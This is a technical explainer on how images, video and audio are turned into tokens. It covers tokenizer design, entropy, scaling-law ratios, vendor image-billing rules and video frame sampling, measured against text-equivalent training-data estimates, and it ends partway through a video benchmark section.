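# Converting images, video and audio into token counts and text-equivalent measures of training data

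## Why images, video and audio have no natural token count

A token is one unit in the sequence that a language model processes. In English text it is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one, and it averages about four bytes. Developers and forecasters count training data in tokens. Many current models also learn from images, video and audio, which software has to convert into tokens. The token count of a text varies only mildly between tokenizers, but the count for a photograph depends mostly on the resolution and compression that engineers choose.

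The difference began to matter when forecasters asked whether text would run out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) projected that language models will use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. By November 2026, *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) described high-quality text as already limiting pretraining, the long first stage of training, more than computing power does. Images and recordings are an obvious place to look for more data. Whether they could fill the gap depends on how much text one image counts for, and Villalobos and colleagues had to choose a figure of about 30 tokens.

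### What a text token is

Most text tokenizers use byte pair encoding. It starts with single bytes or characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into a new symbol. It repeats this until the list of symbols, called the vocabulary, reaches a size the developer chose in advance. If a vocabulary holds only the single letters plus "th" and "ing", the word "thing" becomes two tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and averages 4.57 bytes of English per token.

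A different vocabulary gives a different count, but common tokenizers stay fairly close together. Villalobos and colleagues ran several of them over the same kinds of text and recorded the average number of characters per token:

| Text | GPT-2 | Mixtral | Command R+ | GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 4.15 | 3.8 | 4.17 | 4.31 | 1.1 |
| Web pages | 4.2 | – | – | 4.41 | 1.05 |
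| Code from GitHub | 2.53 | 2.88 | 3.29 | 3.78 | 1.5 |
| Modern Chinese poetry | – | 2.17 | 3.22 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 2.22 | – | – | 2.25 | 1.01 |

The number of bytes per token depends more on the kind of text than on the tokenizer. GPT-4's tokenizer needs almost twice as many tokens for a page of mathematics as for a page of a novel. Villalobos and colleagues used these measurements to set a central value of 4 bytes per token, with a 95% range of 2 to 5. An English word on the web averages 5.5 bytes including its space, so 4.4 bytes per token is equivalent to 0.8 words per token, the other usual figure. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a documentation page for its Gemini models, gives nearly the same rule of thumb, with 100 tokens equal to 60 to 80 English words.

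Newer tokenizers have loosened the agreement a little. When Anthropic changed the tokenizer for its model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) measured 1.46 times as many on one long prompt, which is still within a factor of two. Designs outside the mainstream differ more. A character-level tokenizer gets about one byte per token, and SuperBPE, which allows merges across the spaces between words, gets 6.16. So some of the agreement is convention, and it would weaken if developers moved to very different tokenizers.

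A stronger reason tokens work as a unit for text is that text reaches the tokenizer as an agreed string of symbols from a finite alphabet. A byte-level tokenizer only regroups those symbols, and software can reverse the grouping exactly, so anyone can check a token count by recovering the bytes and counting again.

### Pixels, samples and file sizes

A photograph has no natural units like the letters of an alphabet. Its pixel count depends on the camera and on how the file was last resized. A picture 2,000 pixels square has four times as many pixels as a copy 1,000 pixels square, though both show the same scene. The amount of data in a sound recording likewise depends on the format. Traditional telephone audio uses 8,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, while a CD uses 44,100 in each of two channels, so the same spoken sentence takes about eleven times as many numbers on a CD.

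File size doesn't help either, because it can vary by orders of magnitude with the choice of compression. Villalobos and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring tokens. One of Willison's test files, a screenshot of 3,456 by 2,234 pixels, would take up 23 megabytes uncompressed, at three bytes per pixel. It takes up 3.7 megabytes as a PNG, a format that preserves every pixel. In a lossy format such as JPEG, its size would depend on the quality setting.

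The text rule of four bytes per token would give the PNG 925,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 used 1,578 for it and Opus 4.7 used 4,744, so the rule overestimates the count by a factor of roughly 200 to 600. Willison traced the threefold difference between the models to Opus 4.7's higher resolution limit, which is unrelated to what the screenshot shows. A small image of 682 by 318 pixels took nearly the same number of tokens in both models, 310 in one and 314 in the other.

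Google's *Media resolution* documents a setting for Gemini 3 and 4 that lets users choose whether the same image takes roughly 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens, an eightfold range. For audio, that page gives a fixed rate of 25 tokens per second and Google's general page on counting tokens gives 32, and a second of sound has no token count of its own against which to check either figure.

### How many bits a token holds

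Some image and audio tokenizers imitate the text kind. A trained network cuts the picture or recording into pieces and replaces each piece with the closest match from a fixed list of codes, the codebook, which plays the part of the vocabulary. With a codebook of only four codes, two binary digits are enough to record which one the tokenizer picked. In general a list of $V$ codes allows at most $\log_2 V$ bits per token. A codebook of 65,536 codes allows 16 bits, or two bytes, and an image that becomes 256 such tokens can therefore carry no more than 512 bytes into the model. (Many models that only read images skip the codebook and work with lists of continuous numbers, to which this limit does not apply.)

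The limit is a ceiling, and actual content can sit far below it. The measure of content is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record data under the best available prediction of it:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a good code can spend very little on the expected result.

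Cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode each outcome using an imperfect model's predictions. Someone who codes the lopsided coin as if it were fair uses 1 bit per toss, 0.53 more than necessary. Language models are trained to reduce this quantity, so researchers call it the cross-entropy loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, the loss on that token is 3 bits. Papers often use the natural logarithm instead of base 2 and report the loss in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the same loss is 2.08 nats.

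A text token carries much less information than its number could hold. *Token-Native Storage* (2026) compares six tokenizers in experiments that store English text as token numbers. When each tokenizer used a fixed width for its numbers, an older OpenAI tokenizer with two-byte numbers shrank the text by a factor of 2.27. The other five have larger vocabularies that need three bytes per number, and they shrank it by a factor of 1.50 to 1.60, which is worse only because their numbers take more room. With shorter codes for frequent tokens, all six shrank the text by a factor of 3.30 to 3.40. For the two-byte tokenizer, that is about 11 bits per token, compared with the 16 bits each number occupies at fixed width.

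Those codes use only how common each token is. A language model also uses context, so it needs far fewer bits per token. The best models that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained with the Llama 3 tokenizer at their largest budget reached a loss of 0.848 bits per byte, or about 3.9 bits (2.7 nats) per token. The ceiling for a vocabulary of $V$ = 128,000 tokens is $\log_2 V$, or about 17 bits. Valuing text tokens at this ceiling would overstate their information content more than fourfold, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for a codebook of image patches.

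### Data stock and compute-optimal training

A data stock is the estimated total of existing data that developers could use for training. For the indexed web, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied about 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes of plain text each, which comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. After accounting for uncertainty in each input, they estimate a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. A factor of 1.5 between tokenizers is small compared with that range. In the online summary of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for low-quality pages and repeated use of the good ones.

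To say when models will need that much, a forecaster has to link data to computing power. The standard approximation is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOP), $N$ the number of parameters, meaning the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a fixed $C$, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Compute-optimal training means choosing the split that gives the lowest loss.

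Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for that split by training over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. One of their methods was to fit the loss with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the entropy of natural text, the part of the loss that no model could remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. They concluded that model size and data should increase in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computing budget.

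Forecasters adopted the ratio. If $D = 20N$, then $D = \sqrt{20C/6}$, and a training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations requires about 400 trillion tokens. In the median projection of Villalobos and colleagues, models reach that scale and use up the stock of data in 2028.

The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is a contested rule of thumb. *Skaling* (2026) extrapolates to $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and gets a best ratio of 20 to 40 with one formula and about 380 with a Chinchilla-style fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data is better. Developers often go far past 20 on purpose because a small model trained for longer costs less to run. Llama 3 8B had about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Across 257 published models, Huang and colleagues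 found a median of 1,040 for ordinary (dense) models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

Limisiewicz and colleagues raise the objection that bears most directly on other media. They trained 988 models with an adjustable average of 1 to 12 bytes per token, and 320 more with conventional tokenizers. The best ratio of tokens to parameters changed with the tokenizer, while the best ratio of bytes to parameters stayed near 60 for English. That works out to about 13 tokens per parameter with Llama 3's tokenizer and about 60 with single characters. So even within English, the 20 in the formula applies only to a particular way of tokenizing text, and nobody can apply it to image patches without a new experiment.

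### Sequence length, bits and learning

People often expect one token count to answer three separate questions.

The raw token count is the number of positions that a given tokenizer produces, so it measures exactly how long a sequence the model must process. Training compute is proportional to this count under $C = 6ND$, so training on an image at 2,240 tokens takes eight times as much compute as training on the same image at 280, whatever the image shows.

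Compression and prediction can be used to estimate how many bits the data holds, and the tokenizer is mostly irrelevant to that question. At Google's default setting, a photograph of a blank wall uses about as many tokens as one of a crowded street, though any decent compressor would make the first file much smaller.

The number of bits in a piece of data also doesn't determine how much a model learns from it. A table of random digits holds 3.32 bits per digit, more than most prose holds per letter, but contains nothing that would help a model predict the next digit. A second copy of a book has as many tokens as the first and almost no new bits, yet training on it still helps somewhat. Huang and colleagues estimated from fits for a 134-million-parameter model that four passes over the same text were worth 3.0 to 3.9 passes over fresh text.

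For ordinary English, the three answers rise roughly together, which is why one number has served so well. Limisiewicz and colleagues separated them by padding English text with dummy bytes until it was twice as long. The loss per byte fell by about half, from 0.960 to 0.492 bits, as expected when the same content takes up twice as many bytes. But the optimal number of bytes of data per parameter rose by a factor of only 1.47, whereas it would have doubled if it depended only on content. Real languages differ in a similar way. Hindi needs about 2.6 times as many bytes as English for the same sentences, and its loss per byte is about a third as high.

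A forecast of data exhaustion has to estimate how much a model can learn from images and recordings, so it measures them in text-equivalent tokens. This unit is meant to express an image or a recording as the amount of text that holds as much useful information. The number of these tokens that a forecaster assigns to one image is the conversion factor. Google's default of 1,120 tokens per image is 37 times the 30 that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Both figures can be right, because Google's is the length of the token sequence that represents an image, while theirs is a guess at how much useful information the image holds.

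## Images: counting patches and codes

To turn an image into a sequence, software cuts it into pieces and a network converts each piece into a token.

### From pixels to patches

A patch is a small square of pixels that becomes one visual token. An image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, cut into patches $p$ pixels on a side, gives

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{H}{p} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{W}{p} \right\rceil$$

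tokens. The brackets mean rounding up, because a strip left over at the edge still needs its own patches. When $p$ divides both sides evenly, the count is simply $(H/p)(W/p)$. With 16-pixel patches, a picture 256 pixels square gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens and one 512 pixels square gives 1,024. Doubling the side quadruples the count, even if someone produced the larger file by enlarging the smaller one and it shows nothing new.

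The smallest possible patch is a single pixel. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict an image pixel by pixel, the way a language model predicts text. At one token per pixel, an image 128 pixels square is 16,384 tokens long. They worked mostly with images only 32 pixels square, but even at that size, one pass through the 300 million images in Google's JFT-300M comes to more than 300 billion tokens. Most researchers gave up on this approach because a single pixel means very little and the sequences are long and repetitive. Yan and colleagues found that such models need far more tokens per parameter than text models do, but they expect the approach to become feasible within five years if computing budgets keep growing four- to fivefold a year.

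Many models go the other way and merge neighbouring patches before the language model receives them. Merging each 2-by-2 block cuts the count by four, so 14-pixel patches become 28-pixel tokens and 16-pixel patches become 32-pixel tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI count images in blocks of 28 and 32 pixels respectively, which would fit such a merge, though their documentation doesn't describe the encoders. Choi, Mukesh and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Multimodal Reasoning via Image Prompt Packaging*, mention a stronger case, the document reader DeepSeek-OCR, whose compressor works at a ratio of 16. At that ratio, 4,096 patches would leave 256 tokens. (Some systems also delete individual tokens after encoding, which lowers the count again.)

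The token count also depends on how the image is processed before it is split into patches. The simplest policy is to resize every image to one fixed size. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common choice, 16-pixel patches always give 196 tokens. Resizing a photograph 1,024 pixels square to these dimensions leaves less than 5% of its pixels and shrinks lettering 20 pixels high to about 4 pixels, which is too small to read.

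A model that works at native resolution takes patches from the image at its original size, so a larger image produces more tokens. Developers usually set a cap and shrink any image above it. Tiling is a compromise for encoders that accept only one input size. The software splits a large image into tiles, encodes each separately, and often adds a small overview of the whole image. The token count then rises in jumps. With 512-pixel tiles, widening an image from 512 to 513 pixels adds a second column of tiles.

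### Continuous embeddings and discrete codes

A colour patch 16 pixels on a side is 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. In most models that take images as input but don't generate them, a network turns those numbers into another list, called an embedding, which has the same form as the lists the language model uses for words. The embedding isn't chosen from a codebook, so the limit of $\log_2 V$ bits per token doesn't apply. If an embedding has 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, it can hold 16,384 bits, well over the 6,144 bits of the raw patch.

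Most of that capacity may go unused. Many of these models use an encoder in the style of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions. Yu, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation*, note that such encoders focus on high-level content. A picture rebuilt from their output has the right subject, but its layout and details are inaccurate.

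Continuous embeddings are awkward for a model that has to produce images, because a language model's output is a choice from a list. Discrete tokenizers supply the list through a procedure called vector quantization. First, an encoder network turns the image into a grid of vectors, shrinking each side by a factor $f$. With $f$ = 16, a picture 256 pixels square becomes a 16-by-16 grid. For each vector $z$ in the grid, the quantizer then finds the nearest of the $V$ codes $c_1, \dots, c_V$ in the codebook:

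$$i = \underset{j \in \{1,\dots,V\}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lVert z - c_j \rVert$$

It stores only the index $i$, a whole number that serves as the token. To reconstruct the image, a decoder network looks up the code for each index and generates pixels from the codes.

With 1,024 codes, each index takes 10 bits, so the 256 tokens take 320 bytes, compared with 196,608 bytes for the uncompressed picture. The usual choices for $f$ are 4, 8 and 16, which yield 4,096, 1,024 and 256 tokens for the same picture.

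Engineers train the encoder, codebook and decoder together to reproduce the input. Normally, the rebuilt picture must also be similar to the original, as measured by a second network, and hard for a third network to distinguish from real pictures. These two added goals encourage the decoder to fill in convincing texture wherever the codes don't specify the detail, which makes it hard to judge how much information the codes contain.

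### From 1,024 tokens to 32

Chameleon, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, reads and writes text and images in a single sequence. Its tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens, one for each 16-by-16-pixel square, which is the same density as ordinary patches. Epoch AI, a research organisation that forecasts trends in AI, uses this count as its example of current practice.

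The tokenizer MAGVIT-v2, which a Google team introduced in *Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023), needs only 256 tokens for an image of that size. The team trained separate versions for images 256 and 512 pixels square. Both produce a 16-by-16 grid of tokens, so each token covers four times as many pixels in the larger image.

MAGVIT-v2 uses a codebook of $2^{18}$ (262,144) codes, while most earlier tokenizers had 1,000 to 8,000. Enlarging the codebook had improved reconstruction, but past a certain size, language models trained on the codes began to generate worse images. MAGVIT-v2 avoids this problem by dropping the search for the nearest code. Its encoder outputs 18 numbers at each position, and the quantizer keeps only the sign of each. The 18 signs form an 18-bit number, which is the token. With this method, both reconstruction and generation kept improving as the codebook grew.

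At 18 bits per token, 256 tokens can hold at most 576 bytes. MAGVIT-v2's training loss includes a term that rewards variety in the codes, and the open replication *Open-MAGVIT2* (2024) reports that its tokenizer uses all $2^{18}$ codes. As with text tokens, the actual information content is below the maximum, because some codes can be far more common than others and neighbouring parts of a picture resemble each other.

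Even when the codes are fixed, the token count depends partly on how the generator arranges them in its sequence. Tokens from a vocabulary of 262,144 are hard for a small model to predict, so the team's generator, with about 300 million parameters, predicts each token as two halves with 512 options each. It adds the embeddings of the two halves, which keeps the sequence at 256 positions. If the team had placed the halves one after the other, the same image with the same bits would have counted as 512 tokens.

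Yu and colleagues used far fewer tokens by giving up the grid. In a grid, each token has to describe its own part of the picture, so a clear sky uses up dozens of tokens that all describe the same blue. Their tokenizer, TiTok, splits a 256-by-256-pixel picture into 256 patches and appends 32 extra vectors. It passes them all through a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which every position can draw on every other. TiTok then discards the 256 patch outputs and quantizes only the 32 extras. To rebuild the picture, the decoder receives the 32 codes along with 256 blank placeholders and fills in the blanks.

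The final version of TiTok has a codebook of 4,096 codes, so each token can hold 12 bits. The 32 tokens for a whole picture can hold 384 bits, or 48 bytes. Forty-eight bytes of plain text is eight or nine English words.

### What a 32-token image loses

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained network turns each original and reconstructed image into a list of features, and the FID compares the average and spread of these features between the two sets. Lower is better, and zero means that the averages and spreads match. Yu and colleagues report these scores for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, at 256 by 256 pixels. The byte limits follow from the codebook sizes.

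| Tokenizer | Positions | Codes | Most it can store | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN, original version | 256 | 1,024 | 320 bytes | 7.94 |
| VQGAN, as improved for the image generator MaskGIT | 256 | 1,024 | 320 bytes | 2.28 |
| ViT-VQGAN | 1,024 | 8,192 | 1,664 bytes | 1.28 |
| TiTok, large | 32 | 4,096 | 48 bytes | 2.21 |
| TiTok, base | 64 | 4,096 | 96 bytes | 1.70 |
| TiTok, small | 128 | 4,096 | 192 bytes | 1.71 |
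| Continuous, 4 numbers per position | 1,024 | none | no codebook limit | 0.62 |
| Continuous, 3 numbers per position | 4,096 | none | no codebook limit | 0.27 |

On this score, 32 tokens do as well as the 256 of a good conventional tokenizer but clearly worse than 1,024 discrete tokens. The continuous tokenizers do better still, but that comparison is rough because their training data differed.

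The FID compares collections of pictures, though, rather than each rebuilt picture with its original. A tokenizer that replaced every face with a different, equally realistic one would score almost as well. In one TiTok experiment, Yu and colleagues froze the encoder and the codebook and trained only the decoder for longer. The FID fell by more than half, from 5.48 to 2.21, because the decoder had become better at producing plausible photographs. The 32 codes for each picture did not change, so they held no more information about it than before.

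The size of the network also affects how many tokens an image needs. In early tests, the large TiTok (307 million parameters) with 32 tokens matched the base version (86 million) with 64, which matched the small version (22 million) with 128. Developers can therefore shorten the sequence by using a bigger tokenizer, so the figure of 32 tokens depends as much on TiTok as on the photographs.

Scores that do compare each picture with its original can disagree with each other. The MAGVIT-v2 paper compared its tokenizer with HEVC, a standard video format, on video at the same number of bits per pixel. MAGVIT-v2 did better on a measure of perceived similarity (LPIPS, lower is better), scoring 0.104 to HEVC's 0.199, and human raters preferred it. HEVC did better on pixel accuracy (PSNR, higher is better), scoring 30.1 to MAGVIT-v2's 26.2.

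Compressing an image to 32 tokens seems to favor information about what the picture shows. Yu and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output to name the object in each photograph. The classifier became more accurate as the number of tokens fell. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) likewise describes TiTok's tokens as not tied to fixed positions in the picture and able to capture properties of the whole image.

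Compressing an image into 32 tokens, or 384 bits, discards fine detail, including text. The best models of Limisiewicz and colleagues needed 0.85 bits per byte for English, so 384 bits can record about 450 characters, even if they record nothing else about the picture. The text of a photographed page with 2,000 characters therefore cannot be recovered from 32 tokens, however good the decoder is. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of single objects, so the scores in the table have little bearing on pages, charts and screenshots.

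### Billing rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Companies that sell access to large models publish rules for counting image tokens, and people often quote these rules as though they described training data. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to its Claude models, uses the patch formula with $p$ = 28 and two caps. The caps are 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens for models from Claude 4.7 onwards, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for the others. A 4K frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels counts as 4,784 tokens on the newer models and 1,560 on the older ones, roughly the threefold gap that Willison measured on a large screenshot. An image of 200 by 200 pixels counts as 64 tokens on either.

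OpenAI counts 32-pixel patches and multiplies by a model-specific factor, which is 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra. An image 2,048 pixels square has 4,096 patches and counts as 4,916 tokens at the default setting. The "high" setting first shrinks the image to 1,600 pixels square, so it counts as 3,000. On GPT-5.4, "low" can produce more tokens than "high", so the setting names are not a reliable guide.

Older OpenAI models calculate an image's token count from tiles. The software shrinks the image to fit within a 2,048-pixel square, shrinks it again if needed so that its shorter side is at most 768 pixels, and counts the 512-pixel tiles needed to cover the result. For GPT-4o, each tile counts as 170 tokens, and each image adds a base of 85.

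Google's default of about 1,120 tokens per image applies to Gemini 3 and 4. In June 2026, the company's general page on counting tokens still gave a different rule, under which an image of up to 384 pixels on each side counts as 258 tokens and a larger one counts as 258 tokens per 768-pixel tile.

All of these rules determine what customers pay and how much fits into a request. They may not match the number of positions an image took up when the developer trained the model, and some include commercial adjustments. For example, GPT-4o mini follows the same tiling steps as GPT-4o but counts 5,667 tokens per tile plus a base of 2,833, both 33.3 times the GPT-4o figures. A smaller model's encoder is unlikely to produce exactly 33.3 times as many tokens at every step, so these counts appear to have been set for pricing.

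The rules can also change while a model's name stays the same. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Images and vision* listed a multiplier of 1.62 for GPT-5.4 mini. By October, OpenAI had lowered it to 1.2, which cut a 1,024-patch image from 1,659 tokens to 1,229. For GPT Image 1, a model that edits pictures, the input fidelity setting adds 4,160 tokens to any square image, which could otherwise use as few as 194.

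Choi and colleagues exploited the gap between an image's price and its content by printing the user's question onto the image. Under tile billing, the added strip of text may need no extra tiles and so cost nothing. In January 2026, an image token cost the same as an input text token on all three models they tested. On questions about 1,000 pathology images, the method cut costs by 56% with GPT-4.1 and 6% with GPT-4o but raised them by 36% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They suggest that Anthropic's rule at the time, one token per 750 pixels of area, explains part of the increase. Billing rules can't fully explain the results, because the two OpenAI models share a tile rule but saved very different amounts.

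### One photograph, twelve counts

Take a photograph 1,024 pixels square. The table gives its raw token count under each scheme, after whatever resizing the scheme requires.

| Scheme | Size used (pixels) | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-pixel prediction | 1,024 × 1,024 | one per pixel | 1,048,576 |
| GPT-4o mini, billing | 768 × 768 | 2,833 + 4 × 5,667 | 25,501 |
| 16-pixel patches | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
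| Claude, billing | 1,024 × 1,024 | 37 × 37 | 1,369 |
| GPT-6 Astra, billing | 1,024 × 1,024 | 32 × 32 × 1.2 | 1,229 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default billing | set by Google | fixed allotment | about 1,120 |
| Chameleon | 512 × 512 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
| GPT-4o, billing | 768 × 768 | 85 + 4 × 170 | 765 |
| MAGVIT-v2 | 512 × 512 | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| DeepSeek-OCR's ratio of 16, applied to 16-pixel patches | 1,024 × 1,024 | 4,096 ÷ 16 | 256 |
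| 16-pixel patches after a resize | 224 × 224 | 14 × 14 | 196 |
| TiTok | 256 × 256 | 32 codes | 32 |

The three companies' current billing rules agree to within about a quarter only for images near this size, so the figure of a little over 1,000 tokens does not apply to photographs in general. At 200 by 200 pixels, Anthropic charges 64 tokens and OpenAI's formula gives 59, while Google's default allotment is still up to about 1,120.

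TiTok uses 1/128 as many tokens as plain 16-pixel patches. Resizing accounts for a factor of 16, since TiTok works from a picture with a sixteenth of the pixels. The remaining factor of 8 comes from the tokenizer, which uses one token for every 2,048 pixels, while the patches use one for every 256. TiTok's reconstruction scores leave out the detail lost in resizing, because they compare its output with the resized 256×256 version.

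A billion photographs of this size come to 32 billion tokens with TiTok, about 2% of the text that Chinchilla trained on. The same photographs cut into 16-pixel patches come to 4.1 trillion tokens, almost three times Chinchilla's training set.

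## Video: frame sampling and compression over time

A video is a sequence of still images, called frames, usually with a soundtrack. Films run at 24 frames per second, so an hour of film has 86,400 frames, most of them nearly identical to the one before. Tokenizing every frame separately would be wasteful, so developers skip most frames, merge neighbouring ones, or do both.

### The formula

The number of visual tokens in a video is

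$$N = \frac{D \times r \times n}{\tau}$$

where $D$ is the length in seconds and $r$ is the frame sampling rate, the number of frames per second that the software passes to the model. The number of tokens per frame, $n$, depends on resolution and patch size, as it does for a photograph. The compression over time, $\tau$, is the number of sampled frames that share one set of tokens. If the model encodes every frame separately, $\tau$ = 1. A 10-second clip sampled at 2 frames per second, with 256 tokens per frame and frames merged in pairs, comes to 10 × 2 × 256 / 2 = 2,560 tokens.

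The frame rate of the original file does not affect the token count unless the model uses every frame. At one sampled frame per second, a sports broadcast recorded at 60 frames per second gets the same token count as a film of equal length recorded at 24.

### Sampling for models that interpret video

Models that answer questions about videos often sample about one frame per second, the default for Google's Gemini. Some developers sample training video at the same rate. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took one frame per second from YouTube videos and other collections, shrank each frame to 224 pixels square and encoded it as a separate image.

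Once a video reaches a cap on the number of frames, its token count stops growing with its length. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 2 frames per second for most tests, with at most 2,048 frames and 224,000 video tokens. At that rate a video reaches the frame cap after 17 minutes. An hour-long video gets one frame every 1.8 seconds, and a two-hour film gets no more tokens than an hour-long one. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, took 32 frames from every video for the model InternVL3.5, regardless of length. For GPT-5 it sampled one frame per second, but in videos longer than 80 seconds it combined every four frames into one two-by-two image.

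Some of these models also merge frames using space-time blocks. Each block covers the same small square in two or more consecutive frames and becomes one token. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) inspected 16 open models and found that eight, including the Qwen-VL family, use two-frame blocks, while the other eight encode each frame alone.

Zhao and colleagues found that the trained networks give the two frames in a block almost identical weights, so each token encodes little more than their sum, although it could also record how the picture changes between them. This does little harm when the frames are close together. But in long videos, frames more than two or three seconds apart are hardly more alike than frames from different videos, so the sum overlays two largely unrelated pictures. Encoding each frame separately doubled the token count and raised accuracy on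 long videos by 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points in the three models Zhao and colleagues tested.

### Video tokenizers for generation

A model that generates video has to produce smooth motion, so it can't work from one frame per second. Developers keep most of the frames and compress them with a video tokenizer, a trained network that turns a clip into a shorter, coarser grid and can rebuild the clip from it. If one position in the grid covers $\tau$ frames and a square of $s$ by $s$ pixels, a clip of $T$ frames, each $H$ by $W$ pixels, has

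$$N = \frac{T}{\tau} \times \frac{H}{s} \times \frac{W}{s}$$

positions. This is the same formula as before, with $T = D \times r$ and $n = (H/s)(W/s)$.

Many of these tokenizers are causal, which means that they encode each moment using only that moment and earlier ones. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) describes the tokenizer of Wan, an open video generator. It encodes the first frame alone. The later frames pass through two layers that each halve the number of time steps, so every further step covers four frames:

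$$T_{\text{steps}} = 1 + \frac{T-1}{4}$$

An 81-frame clip becomes 21 steps. A single frame becomes one step, so the same tokenizer can handle a photograph as a one-frame video.

The next table gives the compression ratios of several systems. The ratio in the first row comes from *EmbodiedVAE* (2026), and the others come from *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (Ramanana Rahary, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The last column applies each ratio to video of 256 by 256 pixels at 24 frames per second.

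| Tokenizer | Frames per step | Pixels per position | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGVIT-v2, Emu3, CogVideoX, original Wan | 4 | 8 × 8 | 6,144 |
| Cosmos (NVIDIA) | 8 | 8 × 8 | 3,072 |
| Wan 2.2 | 4 | 16 × 16 | 1,536 |
| DC-AE, an image tokenizer | 1 | 32 × 32 | 1,536 |
| CADRE, one of seven versions | 2 | 32 × 32 | 768 |
| LTX-2 | 8 | 32 × 32 | 192 |

The same second of video therefore has 32 times as many positions in the first row as in the last. Tokenizers also differ in how much they store at each position. *EmbodiedVAE* reports that OpenSoraPlan's tokenizer has the same grid as the original Wan but stores 8 numbers per position instead of 16. The generator may also merge positions after tokenization, so the count depends on whether it is taken before or after merging.

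Engineers choose these ratios partly to meet limits on response time, which are unrelated to what the video shows. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues study world models, which generate video in response to a user's or robot's actions. A model that compresses eight frames into one step has to wait for eight actions before generating anything, which takes 400 milliseconds at 20 frames per second. People notice a lag of about 230 milliseconds in their own movements, so an interactive system needs less compression over time, and therefore more tokens at a given resolution, than one that makes films offline.

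A video's content affects how much it can be compressed without losing much quality. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues trained the same kind of world model on several tokenizers in four settings. Compression over time reduced quality only slightly when the camera was still, as in most robot manipulation. When the camera moved, as in driving, keeping more frames and compressing each one more heavily worked better.

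### What sampling discards

Sampling a film once per second discards 23 of every 24 frames. An event lasting a quarter of a second has a one-in-four chance of appearing in a sampled frame, and a single frame may show a ball in the air but not which way it is moving. The visual token count also excludes the soundtrack, which a model can use only if the developer encodes it separately.

*Time Blindness* (2025) used an extreme case, videos whose content is visible only through motion. Three people identified about 95% of the content at 20 or 30 frames per second, 59% at 10 and none at 1. The four models tested scored zero at every rate, so the extra frames didn't help them, even though people could identify the content from those frames.

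Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, measured the effect of frame rate on more ordinary footage. They wrote 1,000 questions about brief events, such as an object falling or a button flashing on a screen. In a sample of 300 questions, 88% of the relevant events lasted a second or less. Four models answered the full set at four frame rates, with these accuracies:

| Model | 1 frame/s | 5 frames/s | 8 frames/s | 16 frames/s |
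|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |

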